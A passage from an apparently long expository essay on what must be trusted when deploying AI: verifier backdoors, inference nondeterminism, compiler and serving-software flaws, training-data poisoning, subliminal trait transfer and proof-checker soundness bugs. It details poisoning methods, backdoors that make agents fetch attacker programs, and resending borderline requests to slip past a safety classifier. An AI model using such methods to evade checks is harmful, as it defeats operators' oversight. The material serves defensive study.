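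Zombori and colleagues also found a defence that takes little computation: changing every weight at random by about one part in a billion. This hardly affects a network without a backdoor, and the accuracy of the digit classifier stayed at 98.11%. In the backdoored network, the two huge weights no longer cancel. About half the time, this leaves the switch stuck off and disables the backdoor. Otherwise the switch still works but the verifier can detect it, and verification exposed the backdoor on 98.3% of the test images. The defence defeats one known trick, and they expected other tricks to follow.

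### Proofs about a network that nobody runs

That attack relied on a fault in the solver, so it does not work on the many newer verifiers that use no such solver and instead calculate safe upper and lower limits for each layer in turn. In 2025, researchers designed networks that defeat even these verifiers without causing any mistake in their calculations. The verifier's result is correct for the network in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network flips its labels in one particular environment.

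The example with 100 million shows how a network could detect which software is running it. Software that adds from left to right gets 0, software that adds the 1 last gets 1, and later layers can use the difference to make the network behave well on the tester's machine and badly on the customer's. A design flaw in a chip could similarly make seL4 behave in ways its proof rules out.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this gap on a certifier that should have been as safe as any. Tobler and colleagues had written and formally verified the certifier, which is based on Lipschitz constants. It calculates with exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors of its own.

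On three ordinary classifiers, Murray found false certificates only at very small distances, between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. Murray also searched the test images at the distances people normally use and found none. Certificates at those distances were sound in practice, but only because these networks happened to have small rounding errors, which the certifier does not check.

Murray then altered the digit classifier by giving every neuron in the last hidden layer a bias of one million and the output layer biases that cancelled it. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing. In the 32-bit format, numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, so the small signals that decide the label are rounded coarsely. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the verified certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, Murray found a nearby image that the network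 labelled differently, so the certificates were false. The same change produced at least 204 false certificates on a classifier for pictures of clothing and 370 on one for colour photographs.

The repair is a stricter test. With *m* now the lead that the network really calculates, rounding included, the new certifier requires

*m* − *L* × *ε* − (*E*₁ + *E*₂) > 0,

where *E*₁ is the most that rounding can distort the lead for the image itself, and *E*₂ is the most it can distort the lead for any image within distance *ε*. Both rest on a standard result about sums. Leaving aside numbers too small for the format, when a computer adds *n* products, in whatever order, the error is at most

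((1 + *u*)ⁿ − 1) × (the sum of the products' sizes, ignoring signs),

and *u* is 2⁻²⁴ for the 32-bit format. For the 784 pixels of a digit image, the factor is about 0.00005. The certifier works this out for each layer, carries the error forward to the next, and checks that no number can grow too large for the format.

It rejected every false certificate that Murray had found. The share of test images it certified fell only from 95.7% to 95.5% on digits, but from 46.1% to 18.9% on colour photographs. Comparing the network with a 64-bit copy of itself before deployment raised the share for photographs to 33.0%.

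A proof in Rocq covers the theory, but the certifier is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python, which Murray checked against the output of the older, verified program. The experiments avoided TensorFlow, a common framework, because it replaces extremely small numbers with zero, and the main theory assumes that nothing does this. The certifier's guarantee for a real product would therefore depend on whether the third-party software running the model replaces these numbers with zero.

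The method is also far from usable on large language models. The image classifiers had at most twelve hidden layers of up to 512 neurons, and with 16-bit numbers, which large language models commonly use, the certifier could not certify a single image.

Verifiers can also have ordinary bugs. The yearly competition for neural network verifiers now includes SoundnessBench, a set of small networks for which the organisers already know the answer. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every problem in the 2025 set had a hidden counterexample that the usual attacks struggle to find, so a verifier that reported "safe" almost certainly had a bug. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes a version with a second type of network. Fonseca and colleagues had recommended the same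 precaution for proof tools.

### Why identical requests get different answers

Nobody has proved much about what a large language model will answer, so people rely on testing it. Test results apply to later use only if the inference stack, which is all the software and hardware between the weights and the user, computes the same thing both times. At the top of the stack, serving software receives requests and groups them into batches. Routines from a machine-learning compiler or a library do the arithmetic on a GPU or a similar processor.

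A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software running the model picks one, usually partly at random. At a setting called temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so the same question should always get the same answer.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines, an AI company, sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

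Thinking Machines repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same bits each time. Nearly all the routines a language model uses to produce answers are repeatable in this way. This showed that the main reason a model's answers to the same prompt vary is not, as many people had thought, that the GPU's thousands of small calculations may finish in a different order each time.

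The answers vary with how many other requests the server is handling. When it is busy, it processes many requests in one batch, and a single GPU core can compute each sum. When it is quiet, some cores would be idle, so the routine splits each sum between several cores and adds the partial results. Suppose the numbers are 1, 100,000,000, −100,000,000 and 1, in the 32-bit format. The exact sum is 2, but one core adding from left to right gets 1. Two cores that each add a pair get 100,000,000 and −100,000,000, which total 0.

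Real differences are far smaller than this, but they can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely, and every later token depends on that choice. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the batch size, the number of GPUs and the GPU model can all change answers significantly, especially in reasoning models, whose long chains of thought give an early rounding difference more time to grow.

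Thinking Machines fixed the problem by rewriting the routines so that the order of addition never depends on the batch. To add up 1,000 values, for instance, its routine always splits them into three blocks of 256 and one of 232, however many cores are free. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the new routines instead of 26.

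Some operators will accept that tradeoff, but many will not. When a model's outputs are not exactly reproducible, rerunning it is a weak check on whoever ran it first. A customer who repeats a request to a busy server and gets a different answer cannot tell whether the cause is a rounding difference, a fault, or a provider that has quietly substituted a cheaper model.

*TAO* (2025) measures the variation, sets a tolerance for each type of operation in the network, and accepts any result within that tolerance. If two parties disagree about a result, the method narrows the dispute to a single operation, which takes little computation to check. An attacker can still make changes that stay inside the tolerance, so the tolerances have to be tight.

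### Three faults at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three unrelated faults that overlapped in time, all in its inference stack rather than in the model weights.

| Fault | When | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | From 5 August | Some Sonnet 4 requests went to servers set up for much longer conversations |
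| Wrong setting on Google's TPU chips | From 25 August | The software sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear |
| Compiler error | From 25 August | The software sometimes lost the likeliest token |

The routing fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. Then a routine change to how Anthropic spread the load sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users were affected repeatedly while others noticed nothing. The wrong setting put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and syntax errors into code.

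*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains the compiler error in the most detail. Claude calculated the probabilities of the next token in a 16-bit format, but TPUs work most naturally with 32-bit numbers, so the compiler, XLA, raised some operations to 32 bits, as its default settings allowed. Two steps that should have identified the same token as most likely could then give different results.

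A simplified example shows how software can wrongly discard the most likely token. Suppose that token has a probability of 0.6. This 16-bit format has only 8 significant bits, so it stores 0.6 as 0.6016. One step uses the rounded figure as the cut-off, and another compares the 32-bit figure with it. The extra precision in the second step makes the software discard the token, because 0.6 is below 0.6016.

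Anthropic had already seen a dropped token in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers rewrote that part of the code, believed they had fixed the cause, and removed the workaround. This exposed a deeper error in XLA. A fast, approximate routine for finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model settings. Whether the error appeared also depended on which operations ran before or after the routine, and on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) lists Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 as the affected models, and a later update adds Opus 3.

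Yang and colleagues tested C compilers by comparing the output of several. This is harder with machine-learning compilers because two correct ones will give slightly different numbers, so a tester has to decide how large a difference counts as a bug.

Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations did not show the decline that users reported. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* gives several reasons, including that Claude often recovers from a single wrong token and that privacy rules kept engineers from reading most conversations. The evaluations also did not run continuously on the servers that users reached, where a routing error would have been visible. Anthropic has since begun running them there continuously and has switched to an exact routine for finding the most likely tokens, which is slightly slower.

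When users again reported worse answers in spring 2026, Anthropic found three faulty changes in Claude Code and related products. Its report, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, says the inference layer was unaffected.

### Backdoors from machine-learning compilers

XLA's error was an accident, but an attacker could also tamper with a compiler deliberately, as Thompson did. In 2022, Tim Clifford and colleagues published ImpNet, an attack in which a rigged machine-learning compiler adds a backdoor to a network while translating it for the chip. When a secret pattern appears in the input, the compiled network gives the answer the attacker wants.

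Inspecting the training data or the weights does not reveal the backdoor, because neither contains it. Thompson's login backdoor was likewise absent from the login program's source. ImpNet does not need to copy itself into later compilers, because an attacker who controls the compiler can infect every network it compiles. A defender could recompile the network with a trusted compiler but could not simply compare the two binaries bit by bit, and random test inputs would almost certainly not include the secret pattern.

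Simin Chen and colleagues showed in 2025 that an attacker may not need to tamper with the compiler. With three official, unmodified compilers, they made networks in which a backdoor trigger did nothing before compilation but worked every time afterwards. The attack exploits the small numerical differences that compilation introduces, much as the earlier attacks exploited rounding. Tools that search for backdoors found nothing when run on the networks before compilation.

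They also examined 100 popular models from Hugging Face, a site where people share models. In 31 of them they found inputs that acted as triggers once the model was compiled, although nobody had planted any. Accidental triggers are mostly a nuisance, since they have no chosen purpose, but they do mean that a safety test on the uncompiled model tests a slightly different model from the compiled one.

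### Flaws in serving software

Serving software processes untrusted input from the internet, and its security record is poor for something so many companies depend on. In August 2025 the security company Wiz described a chain of flaws in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server. An error message revealed the name of a private block of memory, and an attacker could use that name to take over the server without logging in.

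Three months later another security company, Oligo, reported one mistake shared by several projects. The projects' components exchanged messages in pickle, a Python format that lets the sender make the receiver run any code. Meta had fixed the problem in its own software for Llama models in 2024. Oligo then found it in vLLM and SGLang, two of the most widely used open-source serving programs, and in products from NVIDIA and Modular. Developers had copied some of the code, including its comments, from one project to another.

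In early 2026, vLLM's developers fixed a flaw that occurred when a user sent a broken image: the error message disclosed an address in the server's memory. An attacker could combine this flaw with a bug in a video decoder to run code on the server. The decoder came from a separate project, and many operators probably did not know it was part of their trusted base.

Whoever controls the serving software can read every request, steal the weights and change any answer. Neither a proof about the network nor a fingerprint of its file would detect this.

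### What this means for a small safety check

Companies often add a small component that decides whether a model's answer may go out. It may be a few hundred lines of ordinary code or a small neural network that scores text for danger. If it runs on the same machine as the model, Anderson's three requirements from 1972 apply: it must be tamper-proof, always invoked and small enough to verify. An attacker who takes over vLLM can alter or skip the check, so even one small enough to verify fails the other two requirements.

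When a check is itself a neural network, its scores also depend on the arithmetic of the software stack that runs it. If it blocks any text that scores 0.5 or more, and a request scores 0.49999 on a busy server and 0.50001 on a quiet one, a user can resend the request until it gets through. Lowering the limit doesn't remove the problem, but it shifts it to less dangerous text.

Shared faults matter more, because a second component helps most when the two fail independently, as with two compilers that check each other. A compiler error like XLA's, a GPU bit flip or a silently faulty core could affect the model and the check at the same time, so the check would be least reliable when the model was faulty.

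Where a check is placed also affects which errors it can catch. The XLA error dropped tokens after the network had calculated its probabilities, so a monitor of the network's internal activity would have found nothing wrong. A monitor of the finished text would at least have received the faulty output.

Operators can avoid much of this by running the check on a separate machine, with different serving software and a different compiler, and sending every answer through the check before release. If the check is a neural network, integer arithmetic of the type Jia and Rinard recommend would let others reproduce its decisions exactly. Operators still have to trust the separate machine's operating system, compiler and processor, and a short piece of code has to deliver the model's answer to that machine complete and unchanged.

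## The data and training code behind a model's weights

Every defence for the inference stack takes the weights as given. A provider with sound chips, a verified compiler and flawless serving software would still run the weights that training produced, including any backdoor in them.

Training starts from random weights. A software framework such as PyTorch feeds the model a batch of text and compares the model's prediction of each next token with the actual token. The framework then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this with new batches, often many thousands of times. Anyone who relies on the model also relies on the text, the framework and everything the framework depends on.

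### Where training resembles compiling

| Ordinary program | Model |
|---|---|
| Source code | Training data |
| Compiler | Training framework |
| Build settings | Random starting weights, order of the data and other settings |
| Binary | Weights |

The comparison with compilers is a good reason to guard training data as carefully as source code, but the checks people use on compilers mostly don't work on models.

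Programming languages have defined rules, so whether a binary matches its source code has a definite answer. A billion web pages of training data don't determine how a model should answer a new question, so a proof about the weights has no specification to start from, except for narrow properties, such as an image's label staying the same after small changes to the image.

Training runs also rarely repeat bit for bit, because thousands of GPUs may add numbers in a different order each time. Each step starts from the weights produced by the previous one, so an early rounding difference carries into every later step.

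Using an unrelated compiler doesn't help either. Wheeler's double-compiling works because the first output is itself a compiler, which can compile the source again. Weights can't compile anything, so there is no second step that would make the results of two untampered runs match. Since untampered runs in different frameworks produce different weights, a difference doesn't show that either run was tampered with. Testers can compare how the models behave, but they won't see a backdoor unless a test includes its trigger.

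### Strangers can edit the data

Someone who wants to add text to a language model's training data can post it on a website and wait for a crawler, a program that collects web pages, to pick it up. They don't have to win a project's trust first, as the xz attacker did. Nobody will read the whole collection. A hundred billion tokens, a modest amount today, is about 75 billion words, which would take a person reading 250 words a minute nonstop about 570 years.

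Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked whether an attacker could be sure of getting their data into a particular dataset. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, because the images take up too much space or belong to other people. Each user downloads the images separately, perhaps years later. Meanwhile, some of the domains expire, and anyone can buy them and put different images at the old addresses.

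An attacker could have controlled at least 40,000 of the roughly 400 million images in the LAION-400M dataset, or 0.01%, for $60 a year. Carlini and colleagues replaced only 1,000 images in their own copy, and the model they trained on it put a chosen image in the wrong category 60% of the time. They bought several expired domains, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. They found no evidence that anyone had carried out the attack.

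Their other attack used Wikipedia, where editors undo much of the vandalism within minutes. Datasets use official snapshots, which copy the articles twice a month in a predictable order. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict when the snapshot would reach an article to within about half an hour. An attacker could make an edit just before then, and the snapshot would keep it even if an editor removed it minutes later. The researchers estimated that this could work for 6.5% of English articles. Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive users, so a real attacker would probably succeed with far fewer.

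An attacker can also leave comments on other people's websites. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often such a comment would reach a finished dataset. They found comment sections on 3.4% of crawled pages. When they substituted their own text for comments in stored copies of such pages, 71.9% of it survived the conversion from web page to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters for language and quality. The chance for an arbitrary page is therefore

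0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013.

An attacker would have to try commenting on about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the dataset, which is feasible with automation. The estimate may be too high, because some sites have defences against automated posting that a stored page does not show.

### How many documents a backdoor needs

The figure of 250 comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (another word for weights), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began like an ordinary one, continued with a trigger phrase, and ended in several hundred random tokens. They wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

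The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed a fixed share, such as 0.1%, which for that model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length. If the number of documents needed stays constant, poisoning becomes easier as datasets grow, because there are more places to plant them.

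Souly and colleagues chose a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish, partly because they could measure its effect without further training. Producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could want. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German slowly weakened as they continued training on clean text.

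### What later training removes

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a more dangerous backdoor, from pretraining through agent training. They trained models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands on a user's computer. When the trigger appeared, the agent was meant to run a command that downloads and starts a program from the attacker's website.

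One trigger was a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any folder path containing the word "anthropic", which would occur naturally on some computers. The table gives the share of requests for which the agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Parameters | Folder path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
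| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The measure favours the attacker, because an 8% chance of success on each attempt, if it were the same for every request, would give a 93% chance of at least one success in 32 attempts. But an agent may encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests and almost never issued the command without the trigger.

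These results came from documents that *stated* the rule in ordinary prose, for instance in a note about a software fix. Documents that showed an assistant obeying the trigger in a conversation were far less effective, with 3.2% instead of 92.7% for the folder path in the largest model. This makes filtering the data harder, because an ordinary technical note is harder to spot than a fake conversation.

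The constant of 250 does not hold for this backdoor. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare string, the largest model issued the command for only 1.4% of requests.

Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend with size. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over its rival, such as Citroën over Renault. Before further training, the poison shifted the models' choices by about 19 percentage points at every size. After instruction training on clean data, about 40% of the shift remained in the smallest model and under 15% in the two largest.

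The difference may come from the trigger. Graf and colleagues' poison had none, so training on ordinary conversations could directly affect the kind of answer the poison had changed. Clean data almost never contains a backdoor's trigger, so training on it doesn't directly counter the backdoor. This is a guess, since the two teams also used different models, data and measures.

Other results from 2026 are mixed. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that a backdoor planted during fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset) stopped working after clean training on people's preferences. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) found that clean fine-tuning greatly weakened backdoors in programming agents, but that later reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results, could preserve what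 was left and sometimes strengthen it. An attacker can also design a backdoor to survive later training.

Clean training is therefore a partial defence, and a better one than recompiling clean source with Thompson's compiler, which left the backdoor in place. But a developer cannot easily tell whether clean training has worked, because testing for a backdoor requires knowing the trigger. The largest model in these poisoning experiments had 13 billion parameters, and leading models are many times larger.

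### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The nearest parallel to Thompson's compiler is subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, explain the usual experiment:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats.
2. They ask it to continue lists of random numbers, such as 378, 232, 489.
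3. They discard every answer that contains anything but numbers in the right format.
4. They fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same original model without the instruction, on the numbers.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats much more often than before.

Someone who reads the numbers finds nothing about cats in them, just as someone who read Thompson's source code found no backdoor.

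Cloud and colleagues found that the trait passed on only when teacher and student came from the same starting model. Their theory offers a reason, and a simplified version is short. Suppose that the teacher has acquired its trait through a small change *d* to its weights. For any input, let *J* be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about *Jd*. One training step that pushes a copy of the original towards those outputs changes its weights by

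*s* = *η* *J*ᵀ*Jd*,

where *η* is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

*d* · *s* = *η* |*Jd*|²,

which is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at worst sideways, whatever the input is about. A student with different starting weights has a different *J*, and the guarantee disappears. Even with the same *J*, the argument does not show that a particular trait, such as loving cats, comes along with the rest.

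Later experiments mostly support the condition, but it is not absolute. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of a preference for cats, dogs or tigers between the OLMo and Qwen model families. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested more thoroughly, with many runs on small models. When teacher and student shared a starting model, 97% of students chose the teacher's animal more often than any student in a comparison group did, and the typical increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different random starting weights and had read their data in a different order, 19% of students did, and the typical increase was 0.8 points.

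The gap mostly closed when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Companies often train small models from larger ones this way, so the condition may protect them less than the number experiments suggest.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. It depended on the settings of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of a conversation. In one case, the student named wolves in 50% of its answers with the standard instruction it had trained with and in 13% without it, compared with 9% for the original model. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model, so the effect doesn't require LoRA.

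A teacher model can pass on a backdoor as well as a harmless liking for wolves, as *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed. The teacher answered in French whenever a question included a woman's name. Students trained only on the teacher's number lists answered 23.5% of such questions in French, and none of the questions with a man's name or no name. These students learned from the teacher's probabilities, but only for the tokens that number lists use. When students trained on the numbers alone, the transfer was weaker and needed 50 times as much data.

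Unlike Thompson's backdoor, which copied itself exactly, this one faded. The teachers had answered in French 95.5% of the time, so about a quarter of the effect survived. If each new generation kept a quarter, the next would answer about 6% of the questions in French, and the one after that about 1.4%. Nobody designed the copying, though, so a developer could pass on a trait without knowing that the teacher had it.

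Using a teacher from an unrelated family is a sensible precaution, much like using an unrelated compiler in Wheeler's method, but it does not stop every attack. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) adapted subliminal learning into a poisoning attack that worked regardless of which model wrote the data or trained on it. The attack survived 11 defences that inspect or alter the data, including having another model paraphrase every example, and it could plant behaviour that only a password triggers. Even a defender who knows exactly how the attacker made the poison cannot filter it out.

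### Flaws in the training code

A training framework, like a compiler, depends on many smaller packages. In 2022, PyTorch's "nightly" builds, which contain the latest changes, used a package called torchtriton that PyTorch kept in its own repository. Someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, the public collection from which most Python users install software. Bitdefender's *PyTorch identifies malicious dependency in its nightly build* explains that the installer fetched the malicious package because it gave PyPI precedence.

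PyTorch (2022) told everyone who installed the Linux nightly build with Python's standard installer between 25 and 30 December to remove it at once. A compromised dependency, torchtriton, collected files and details of the computer and sent them to an outside server, according to Wiz's *PyTorch nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022). The package's creator said they had meant no harm and had deleted the data.

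The impostor stole information and, as far as anyone reported, did not tamper with a model. But a program with the same access as the training code could have changed the data, the weights or the framework itself. An attacker on the training machine can also add poisoned examples directly, without putting them on a website, waiting for a crawler to collect them and hoping they get through the filters.

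Loading a model's weights from an untrusted file can also run an attacker's code, because PyTorch's traditional file format for weights is based on pickle, the format behind the flaws in vLLM and SGLang. PyTorch therefore offered a setting, `weights_only=True`, which its documentation described as safe. In 2025 the researcher Ji'an Zhou showed that a malicious file could run commands even with the setting on, according to the advisory in Docker's *CVE-2025-32434*. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and lists every version up to 2.5.1 as affected. Version 2.6.0 fixed it.

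The exposed users were the careful ones, because they had turned the setting on and relied on it. Until they updated, the trusted base of their whole machine, and of any other model they trained on it, included anyone who had made or altered a model they downloaded.

### What each remedy removes from the base

| Remedy | No longer has to be trusted | Still has to be trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints of the data | Whoever controls the web addresses after collection | Whoever wrote the pages and whoever collected them |
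| Signed model files | Download sites and networks | The holder of the signing key and everything used in training |
| Provenance records | Nothing, until somebody checks them | Whoever wrote the record |
| Repeatable training | The developer's word about which data and code went in | The data and code themselves |

A dataset's maintainer can publish a short fingerprint of each image, so that a downloader can discard any image that has changed. Carlini and colleagues suggested this to the maintainers, and six datasets adopted it. The method fully blocks the attack that uses expired domains, but it also discards many usable images. Of 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched exactly. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million, although websites had often only resized or converted them.

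Fingerprints cannot detect poison that was already on a page when the maintainer collected it, such as a comment or a well-timed Wikipedia edit. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed waiting before releasing a snapshot and applying editors' corrections in the meantime. They estimated that waiting one day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50% to 90%.

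A signature on a model file shows that the holder of a secret key approved exactly those bytes. It protects users from counterfeits on download sites, and would have stopped the fake torchtriton if the installer had required PyTorch's signature. But it doesn't show how the weights were made. SolarWinds signed its own backdoored update, and a developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned data would sign the poisoned weights.

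Provenance records list the data, code and settings behind a model. They are useful when somebody can test them. Tang and colleagues, for example, wanted to use a published family of small models that were supposed to differ in their random starting weights, but found that the starting weights were the same and had to train new models. The record was wrong even though the models had been published openly for research.

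Openness also helps attackers, as Graf and colleagues point out, because a published list of sources and filters shows them where to plant text and how to get it through. But secrecy seems a weak defence. Hu and colleagues' backdoor worked even though they assumed an attacker who knew nothing about the model or its training and could only add documents at random places.

**Repeatable training.** If a developer fixed the order of every addition, as Thinking Machines did for inference, another party with the same data, code and type of chip could in principle repeat the training run and compare the weights bit for bit. The comparison would expose a developer who had lied about the data, and would probably expose a chip that had silently miscalculated. It would not expose poisoned data, because the second model would learn the same backdoor, just as rebuilding xz from the same files reproduced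 its backdoor. Repeating the run would also cost about as much as the original training.

Checking only part of the run takes less computation. The developer could save the weights at regular points, and a checker could repeat a few of the stretches between them. If there are 1,000 stretches and the checker repeats 20 at random, a developer who cheated in 100 stretches would have about a 12% chance of escaping detection, but one who cheated in a single stretch would have a 98% chance. A few hundred poisoned documents would fit easily into one stretch, though a backdoor planted early might fade before the end of the run. Spot checks are therefore good at catching a developer who trained on a largely different dataset, but poor at catching deliberate poisoning.

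Operators can also limit what a model with poisoned weights can do. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, for example by allowing only commands on an approved list, asking a person to confirm risky ones, or confining the agent to an isolated environment. A rule against running newly downloaded programs would stop their backdoor, whatever its trigger. For that one guarantee, the trusted base would include the code that enforces the rule instead of the weights and all the data behind them. But the rule would not stop an agent from writing a subtle flaw into the software it was building. Hu and colleagues name this as a particular concern but did not test it.

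## Bugs in small proof checkers and the move to verified ones

A rule that keeps an AI agent from running downloaded programs depends on the code that enforces it. Somebody can prove that code correct, but the proof depends on the program that checked it. For about fifty years, designers of proof assistants have tried to keep the part of that program that accepts or rejects a proof small.

### Why proof kernels are small

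Most of the code in a proof assistant helps people find proofs, and there is far too much of it to examine. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, describes how Robin Milner addressed this in ML, the programming language he designed for proof assistants. Theorems are a special kind of value that only the proof kernel's functions can create. Each function applies one rule of logic. For instance, one takes the theorems "if A then B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". The rest of the program can search for a proof in any way, but it has to call these functions to get a theorem, so a mistake in the search wastes time without producing a false result.

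The proof assistant HOL Light works this way, and *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015) reports that its proof kernel is a few hundred lines long. That project checked a proof about the densest way to pack spheres. It took about 20 years of labour and 500,000 lines of proof scripts, according to Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. The kernel therefore checked a thousand or more lines of proof for each line of its own code.

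Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) store the finished proof as data, and their proof kernels check it in full. Anyone can export this data and check it again with a different program.

### Letting an AI write the proof

A proof checker runs the same check whoever wrote the proof, so the proof could come from an AI that nobody trusts. The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro base a safety plan on this idea in *Provably safe systems* (2023). AI would write programs together with proofs that the programs meet a specification, and hardware would run only programs that have such a proof. A DNA synthesis machine, for example, would not start without a proof of safety. People would write the specifications, with help from AI. For the rest, Tegmark says in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, a person needs only "a little proof checker".

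Dalrymple and colleagues made a related proposal in 2024 under the name "guaranteed safe AI". *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) explains how a finite proof of this kind can cover infinitely many runs. It uses an invariant, a property that holds at the start, survives every step and rules out the bad outcome. Suppose a gate counts the messages an agent sends and should allow at most five. The invariant is "the count is at most 5". It holds at the start, when the count is 0. Every step preserves it, because the gate sends a message and adds 1 only when the count is below 5. While it holds, the agent cannot have sent a sixth message.

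Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs need complete rules, which physics, chemistry and biology do not have. He argued that even with complete rules, the software would need accurate data about the starting conditions. Omohundro replied in the comments that he agreed with most of the specific points but drew different conclusions, because he thought people would soon face much stronger adversaries and AI would become much better at mathematics.

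Dickson's objection is strong against a specification like "harmless to humans". The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* says that one such proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro's reply answers only half of the objection, because better mathematics would help find proofs but would not supply the missing biology. The objection is weaker against another of Tegmark and Omohundro's targets, that nobody should get into a computer without valid credentials, because people write the rules that computers follow.

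The plan also assumes that the small proof checker is correct. An AI that found a soundness bug in it could get a false theorem accepted, though Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that even the most powerful AI "can't fake safety by proving an incorrect theorem".

### The record before 2026

People look for soundness bugs by trying to prove False, which in proof assistants is a statement that cannot be true. Every other statement follows from False, so a checker that accepts one proof of it can be made to accept any statement.

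Coq had about one critical bug a year, as Monniaux and Boulmé noted when they examined CompCert. Mizar, whose language dates from 1973, has no small proof kernel. For *Reimplementing Mizar in Rust* (2023), Carneiro rewrote Mizar's checker to see whether its library of 65,000 theorems would pass. The language had no specification, so a valid Mizar proof was one that the official program accepted. Only members of the Mizar users' association could see the source code, and Carneiro had to contribute an article about prime numbers to join.

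The library passed the new checker. Carneiro found four soundness bugs in the original program, though no article had exploited them, and a less serious bug that 46 articles relied on. But the new checker had to follow the old code so closely that this limited its ability to detect bugs.

These bugs did little harm because the people writing proofs wanted valid ones. An honest author rarely stumbles on a soundness bug, and usually notices when a proof goes through too easily. The developers of Lean distinguish honest proofs from malicious ones, which are written to trick the checker, and the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs among the malicious. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he had seen no AI agent exploit such a bug without being asked to. Treating unreviewed AI proofs as malicious is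 still sensible, because an AI system that tries thousands of variations until one passes may find a bug that no honest person would look for.

### March to July 2026

In March 2026 Tristan Stérin, working with Claude, found seven proofs of False in Rocq and none in Lean's official proof kernel. Experts had supplied tips for the search, so the result does not measure what Claude could do alone, and it does not fairly rank the two systems. Still, seven is a lot for one project, since critical bugs in Rocq used to turn up about once a year.

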